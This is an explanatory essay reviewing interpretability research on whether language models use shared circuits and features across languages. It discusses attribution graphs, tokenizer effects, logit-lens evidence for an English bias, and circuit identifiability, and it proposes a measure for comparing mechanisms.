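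They made this change by adding a vector to the model's state, built from the decoder vectors $v(f_i)$ of the features in a group:

$$v_{int} = \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} v(f_i)$$

They searched for a good strength $\alpha$ between 1 and 30 for the reasoning circuit and between −30 and −1 for the copying circuit. Whole-number steps would allow up to 900 combinations per prompt, and a prompt counts as a success if any one of them works. As with the antonym swaps, a strong enough signal could also produce the correct answer regardless of what caused the original error. The result is therefore good evidence that the group has the function it is labeled with, but weaker evidence that its absence explains the failure.

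The second prompt is "Football, cycling, baseball are all", which should end in "sports". On this prompt, the balanced model failed only in Arabic, and strengthening the "say sports" features corrected the error. On both prompts, English activates the relevant features more strongly than the other languages do, and the gap narrows as the mixture becomes more even.

Harrasse and colleagues attribute part of the Arabic problem to the tokenizer, even though it was trained on equal amounts of each language. It uses an average of 1.97 tokens per Arabic word and 1.53 per English word. By their measure, 89% of the Arabic tokens are fragments with no meaning of their own, compared with 58% of the English tokens. The tokenizer splits "reading" into "read" and "ing", but it splits the Arabic for "the radar" into "al-r", "ad" and "ar". The model's first few layers then have to reassemble the words before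 further processing.

The vocabulary doesn't seem to favour English at Arabic's expense. Comparing the tokenizer with language-specific ones gave ratios between 0.96 and 1.06 for all five languages. The researchers instead blame the structure of Arabic words, which tokenizers that merge frequent character sequences handle poorly.

They also report that the more a language's words are split, the weaker the direct connection from its token vectors to the features that matter for the answer, with a correlation of −0.82. This is suggestive at best with only five languages. If each language supplied one point, the correlation would have to exceed 0.88 in size to be significant at the usual 5% level. One would also expect a weak direct connection if the model assembles the word first and passes the result on later, so the weakness doesn't establish that less information eventually reaches those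 features.

Fine-tuning gave mixed support for the tokenizer explanation. Afterwards, the early layers assembled Arabic and German words better, as the explanation predicts, but Chinese words less well. The researchers suspect that the model was memorising Chinese patterns instead of learning rules.

Overall, they think weak activations and tokenisation explain the gaps between languages better than missing circuits do. The sports prompt fits this view. The antonym prompt in the 90% model fits it less well because the problem there is a missing group of features, although the group might be active but too weak to pass the pruning threshold.

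### "Nearly identical" and "highly similar"

The February 2026 revision of the paper changed the wording of its main claim. In the first version, from November 2025, the abstract said that the model uses "nearly identical representations across languages". The revision replaced this phrase with "highly similar features", and replaced "pivot language" with "shared multilingual space".

Both changes are improvements. The study did not measure whether the whole internal state for a French sentence is nearly identical to the state for its Arabic translation. A layer can have a high entropy score while each language also uses many features of its own. "Pivot language" was also misleading, because it suggests that the other languages pass through one language, and the tests found no such role for English.

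The amount of sharing differs between pairs of languages. In the balanced model, English shares more features with French and German than with Arabic and Chinese. Three of the five languages are European and use the Latin alphabet, and all five have plenty of text online. The results don't show how a model would treat Swahili or Serbian at 2.5% of its training data.

Model size is a more serious limitation. Harrasse and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not hold for models with 10 billion parameters or more, which could develop additional mechanisms. Llama-3.2-1B is still far smaller than that. Their explanations of failure depend on two tasks, which they also call a small sample. The traced prompts are short and hand-picked, so they have the same weakness as the published cases from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

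Each mixture also has only one model of each size. Entropy rises and falls in all five 12-layer models, so this pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. However, "Men&Women" appears in Arabic at 50% English but not at 70%, and that difference could easily be an accident. A few more runs with different random seeds would show whether it is.

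## Why shared features need not mean a shared mechanism

Multilingual features appear in models with very different training mixtures, even in one trained on no English. But most of this evidence shows when features are active, not how they connect to each other. A feature could be active in both English and French, yet contribute a lot to the output in one language and little in the other.

### Three meanings of "the same circuit"

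When researchers say that a model uses the same circuit in two languages, they can mean that the same features are active, that those features also have the same connections, or that the model follows the same algorithm, possibly with different parts. Two pocket calculators of the same make follow the same algorithm but share no physical parts, so breaking one doesn't affect the other. A model could likewise have English and French antonym circuits with the same design but no shared features.

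An example with invented numbers shows how two languages can have the same features but different connections. Suppose a "large" feature is equally active on the English and French antonym prompts, and the total push towards the right answer is 5 in both:

| | English ("big") | French ("grand") |
|---|---|---|
| Activation of "large" | 5 | 5 |
| Weight of its connection to the answer | 0.8 | 0.3 |
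| Push from "large" | 4 | 1.5 |
| Push from language-specific features | 1 | 3.5 |
| Share of the push that "large" supplies | 80% | 30% |

The weights differ because "big" and "grand" are different tokens, each with its own output vector. In any count of active features, "large" would appear fully shared. But cutting its direct connection would remove most of the English answer's support and less than a third of the French answer's.

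The 30% covers only the direct connection. If the "large" feature also causes 2 of the 3.5 units that come from French-specific features, its total share in French is 70%. French would then depend on the feature nearly as much as English does, but partly through an extra step. A comparison of mechanisms should therefore report both direct and total influence.

The same features can have different roles even within one language. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The features for "4 + 5" push the model to output "9", as they would if the sum ended there. In this context, they also activate features that use 9 as an intermediate result. The activity of the "4 + 5" features alone therefore doesn't show which role they have.

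### English as the default output

The antonym graphs show an asymmetry like the one in the table, although Lindsey and colleagues don't give percentages for it. Multilingual features act more directly on English words, while words in other languages depend more on features that promote one word in one language, such as "big" in Chinese.

The model also selects the output language differently in French and English. French quotation features activate output features for French words, while English quotation features work mainly by double inhibition, suppressing features that would otherwise suppress the English word. For example, one English quotation feature has its strongest negative connection to a feature that promotes "large" in Romance languages such as French and demotes it in other languages, especially English.

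Suppose this second feature normally lowers the score of "big" by 2. When the English quotation feature switches it off, the score ends up 2 points higher than it would have been, although nothing has raised it directly. The quotation features select the language in both graphs, but they do so through two negative connections in English and through positive ones in French. The influence score used for pruning ignores signs, so it would not distinguish these routes.

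Lindsey and colleagues therefore call English the default output. They rightly hedge the point about double inhibition with "seem", since it comes from a few features on one prompt. Still, these differences count against a fully shared mechanism. Only 10 of the 27 multilingual features appear in all three pruned graphs, which also counts against it.

### Do models work in English?

The special role of English in these graphs is relevant to an older dispute about whether multilingual models translate everything into English internally. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, tested this on Llama 2, whose training data is mostly English. They gave it prompts with one obvious answer, such as the Chinese translation of the French "fleur" ("flower"). They chose 139 single-token Chinese words with single-token English translations, so that they could follow the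 probabilities of both 花 and "flower" from layer to layer with the logit lens, the method Wang and colleagues used to study recalled facts.

In the first 40 layers of the 70-billion-parameter model, neither word is likely. The English word dominates from about layer 41 to 70, and the Chinese word takes over in the last ten layers. The pattern is similar in the smaller Llama 2 models and on prompts that ask for a missing word in a sentence.

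It would be natural to conclude that Llama 2 translates into English and back again. Wendler and colleagues don't go that far, because the logit lens detects only the part of a state that affects the scores of output tokens. They measure the size of this part with a quantity called token energy. If $h$ is the state, $u_t$ the output vector of token $t$, and $v$ the number of tokens in the vocabulary, the squared token energy is

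$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v} \sum_{t} \cos^2(h, u_t)}{\frac{1}{v^2} \sum_{t,t'} \cos^2(u_t, u_{t'})}$$

Token energy compares how closely the state aligns with the output vectors and how closely those vectors align with each other. It stays around 20% until layer 70, then rises to about 30% as the model switches to Chinese. Most of the state therefore points in directions that the logit lens can't detect, which could hold the concept, the context or the target language. Wendler and colleagues conclude that the model works in concepts that are biased towards English, not in English itself.

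Converting scores to probabilities can also make a small bias look large. In this model, a state has a length of about 90 and output vectors have an average length of about 1.5, so a token's score is roughly 135 times the cosine between the state and the token's output vector. If the cosine is 0.12 for "flower" and 0.10 for 花, the scores are 16.2 and 13.5. The English word is then about 15 times as likely, even though the angles differ by only about one degree.

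Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, reach a stronger conclusion, that models make key decisions in a space closest to English. They used open-ended text instead of prompts with one right answer. For each word a model generated in French, German, Dutch or Mandarin, they checked whether its English equivalent appeared in the logit lens. For Mandarin, it did for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, which was built to be multilingual.

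Nouns and verbs went through English much more often than grammatical words did. In a French sentence about a boat on a lake, Llama's middle layers gave English words for "eau", "lac" and "soleil" (water, lake and sun), but not for "du" or "le". Some of the counts are ambiguous because some words, such as "water" in Dutch, are spelled the same in English.

Schut and colleagues also tried to steer the models towards 72 target words. They computed a vector from sentences about a topic and added it to the model's state while it generated text. Vectors from English sentences generally worked better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. The researchers argue that in a universal space, vectors from all languages would have worked about equally well. I'm less sure, because these models were trained on far more English than Dutch. English sentences may therefore give a cleaner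 estimate of the topic, which would be an advantage even in a space that favoured no language.

Another of their experiments fits a shared space better. They mixed the model's states for the same question in two languages, such as the capital of Canada in Dutch and English. If each state is the sum of a fact and a language, as in the averaging experiments of Dumas and colleagues, any mixture should preserve the fact. Mixing did leave accuracy largely unchanged. However, the models tended to answer in English, as we'd expect if English is the default output.

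Later researchers disagree about what the Llama 2 result supports. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) lists it as evidence for a language-agnostic space, while *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) cites it as evidence that models pivot through English.

The choice of lens also affects the answer. A tuned lens adds a map at each layer, trained to predict the model's final output. Wendler and colleagues avoided it because this training could hide an English stage before a Chinese answer. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) compares the two lenses and finds that the ordinary logit lens gives more weight to English, while the tuned lens favours the languages the task calls for. A third estimate, which classifies the internal states without decoding them into words, also favours the task's languages, so the tuned lens result is less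 likely to be only a product of its training.

Comparing only English and the target language also misses any third language. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) deals with this by adding up the probabilities of synonyms in 13 languages. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) tested an audio model with English clips and English prompts, yet 38.5% of the top words decoded from the middle layers were Chinese and 52.6% were English. The Chinese words are hard to explain if the model's internal processing is simply in English.

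The idea that English is the default output could reconcile much of this evidence. The logit lens measures how strongly a state would promote each word if the model stopped there. If shared features have stronger direct connections to English words, the lens will show English even when the features are not specific to any language. However, Harrasse and colleagues found that the direct effects of features in their much smaller models did not clearly favour English, so this explanation may not hold for every model.

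"Working in English" can also describe what a model visibly does. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* studies agents that translate a task into English with a tool and then plan in English. When the experimenters removed the tool and controlled for the length of the agents' work, the three models that used English most behaved less consistently across languages. Telling models to reason in the task's language failed more than 99% of the time. An agent could translate tasks and plan in English whether or not its middle layers are biased towards English.

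### The same design in separate models

The calculators have real counterparts in language models. In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-2 Small with CPM-distilled, a Chinese model with the same architecture but different training data. They tested both on sentences like "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier work had found the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses for this task. Some attention heads detect the repeated name, others stop later heads from attending to it, and a final group copies the remaining name.

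The Chinese model, CPM, follows largely the same steps as GPT-2. One difference is that CPM has a head that receives information directly from the heads that detect repetition and lowers the score of the repeated name. GPT-2's circuit lacks this head but has others that lower the scores of names. GPT-2 is also better at the task, with the right name as its top answer 97.5% of the time, compared with 57.5% for CPM.

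These two models share no weights or features, so their similar designs can't come from shared parts. The task probably favours this design. Similar diagrams for English and Chinese in one multilingual model therefore aren't enough to establish a shared mechanism. Researchers also have to show that the same parts appear in both.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often each head in BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model, was important for the name task in English and in Chinese. The correlation between the two languages was 0.72. As a control, they compared the English name task with an unrelated English task and found a correlation of 0.48. Some heads are apparently useful for almost anything, so a fair amount of the overlap between languages has nothing to do with finding the right name. But they also used path patching, which replaces a head's output with its output on a contrasting prompt and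 measures the effect on the answer, and found mostly the same heads in the same roles in both languages. This is good evidence for a shared mechanism on this task, although it doesn't establish that each head contributes equally in both languages.

They also tested the past tense, for which English changes the verb ("walk" to "walked") and Chinese does not. In Qwen2-0.5B, heads that copy the verb matter in both languages, but two heads that favour past-tense words are often active only in English. When the researchers switched off the last few MLP blocks, the model preferred the correct English tense in 47% of cases, down from 97%. The share of cases in which the correct Chinese verb was the top answer barely changed, from about 25% to 24%.

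This looks like a shared circuit with an extra English step. But there is reason for caution, because in Chinese the model usually failed to put the right verb first even before the intervention. *The Same but Different* also covers only two tasks and two languages, and its conference abstract describes the work as a "focused case study".

### Shared features for grammar

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, covered many more languages but looked at features, not whole circuits. They trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. Across 23 languages, they also trained simple classifiers, or probes, for grammatical concepts such as number, gender and tense, with a separate probe for each language that marks the concept. They then found the 32 features that most affected each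 probe.

For the same concept in different languages, these sets of features had an IoU of up to 50%, so up to about 21 of the 32 features were the same. The multilingual features for different concepts overlapped by 13.9% on average, so the sharing isn't just due to features that help with all grammar. Removing the most multilingual quarter of these features from Llama reduced the probes' average performance to 64%, and removing all the multilingual features reduced it only a little further, to 61%.

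This is strong evidence that the model represents grammar in a form common to many languages. It is weaker evidence about how the model uses that representation, because a probe isn't part of the model. A feature could be essential to the probe but have little effect on what Llama writes. Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with a large effect on a probe didn't have a similar effect on the model's text.

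The researchers therefore also changed single features while Llama translated sentences. This often changed the intended property, for example from singular to plural, and rarely affected the others. For some concepts one feature wasn't enough, and they often had to push features beyond their normal range. The experiment shows that shared features can affect the output in several languages, but it doesn't trace what activates those features or which later features they affect.

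Those later connections must differ to some extent, because a plural feature shared between English and French has to affect more words in French. English marks the plural only on the noun in "the small cats", while French also marks it on the article and the adjective in "les petits chats".

### Parallel pathways

A model may use several routes to an answer at once. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one route estimates that the sum is near 92, while another works out that it ends in 5. The model combines them to get 95. The Dallas graph also has two routes, one through Texas and one directly from Dallas to Austin.

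Suppose the Texas route supplies 70% of the push towards "Austin" in English and 20% in French, with the shortcut supplying the rest. Both graphs would contain the same features and arrows, but the model would reach the answer mostly by reasoning on the English prompt and mostly by recall on the French one. A strong enough swap could hide this difference, but blocking the Texas route would reveal it, because the French prompt would probably still produce "Austin".

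This can happen even if every route exists in both languages. Differences in training data could be enough to cause it, for instance if French text mentioned Dallas and Austin together more often than it described Austin as the capital of Texas.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

Comparing circuits across languages also assumes that each language has one correct circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough for an exhaustive search. They use "identifiability" to mean that only one explanation meets the chosen standard.

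One of their networks computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, using two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers found 85 different parts of this network that each still gave every correct answer when the rest was removed. Each part had, on average, about 536 valid interpretations as a series of logic gates. That makes more than 45,000 explanations in all, most of them incompatible with one another.

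If researchers searched for a circuit in English and again in French, and each search returned one of the same 85 equally good candidates at random, they would find the same circuit only about 1% of the time, even if the model used exactly the same mechanism in both languages. Conversely, a search method biased toward a certain kind of circuit could find matching ones even if the model used a different mechanism in each language.

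Attribution graphs are less prone to this problem than the search for XOR circuits, because they show how active features contribute to an answer. The search looks for any part of the model that could produce the answer alone. But researchers can still draw several graphs of the same computation, depending on the transcoder, the pruning threshold and how they group features.

It's unclear how serious the problem is for language models. In the toy networks, the number of explanations fell as the researchers added tasks, up to four, and a language model has far more than that. But widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

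One pragmatic response is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it lets us predict and control behaviour. This is a good defence of the swap experiments, which test prediction and control. It doesn't help with the claim of a shared mechanism, because that claim is about which connections the model actually uses.

### The case for a partly shared mechanism

Lindsey and colleagues call the three antonym circuits "very similar" but never claim that they are identical. They include a language-specific part in each circuit and report that English has a special role. The differences between languages therefore count more against broader readings of the result, such as a universal "language of thought", than against the original claim.

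Even a partly shared mechanism rules out completely separate circuits for English, French and Chinese, and it predicts which changes to a model should carry over between languages. Changing the shared antonym features should affect all three languages, while changing a French output feature should mostly affect French. The past-tense experiment found both kinds of effect in one model. Disabling the copying heads harmed performance in both English and Chinese, while disabling the last MLP blocks harmed it only in English.

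Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that shared concepts help explain why training a model to be less toxic in one language also makes it less toxic in others. Shared concepts could have this effect even if each language had its own final steps.

### How to test for a shared mechanism

A test of the fourth claim would have to compare connections, their signs and their share of the computation. Suppose researchers have matched the features and positions in two graphs. For each connection $e$, let $s_e$ be its signed strength in English divided by the sum of the absolute strengths of all the connections compared, and let $s'_e$ be the same quantity in French. One simple measure of the difference is

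$$D = \frac{1}{2} \sum_e \left| s_e - s'_e \right|$$

$D$ is 0 if the languages use the same connections in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no connections in common. For the connections to the answer in the opening example, $D$ is 0.5 if we treat the English-specific and French-specific output features as counterparts, and 0.7 if we don't. Researchers should report both, since the lower value measures how much the designs differ and the higher one measures how much the parts the model uses differ.

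The sum should include the connections from error nodes and the attention step between "antonym" and "large". As with the overlap scores, a paraphrase in the same language would provide a baseline.

The last step would be to test the graphs in the original model by blocking one of the feature's connections at a time and leaving the others intact. In the example, blocking the direct connection from "large" to the answer should remove 80% of the feature's effect on the answer in English and 30% in French. A shared mechanism would require similar losses in both languages for most of the important connections, on prompts the researchers chose before tracing them.
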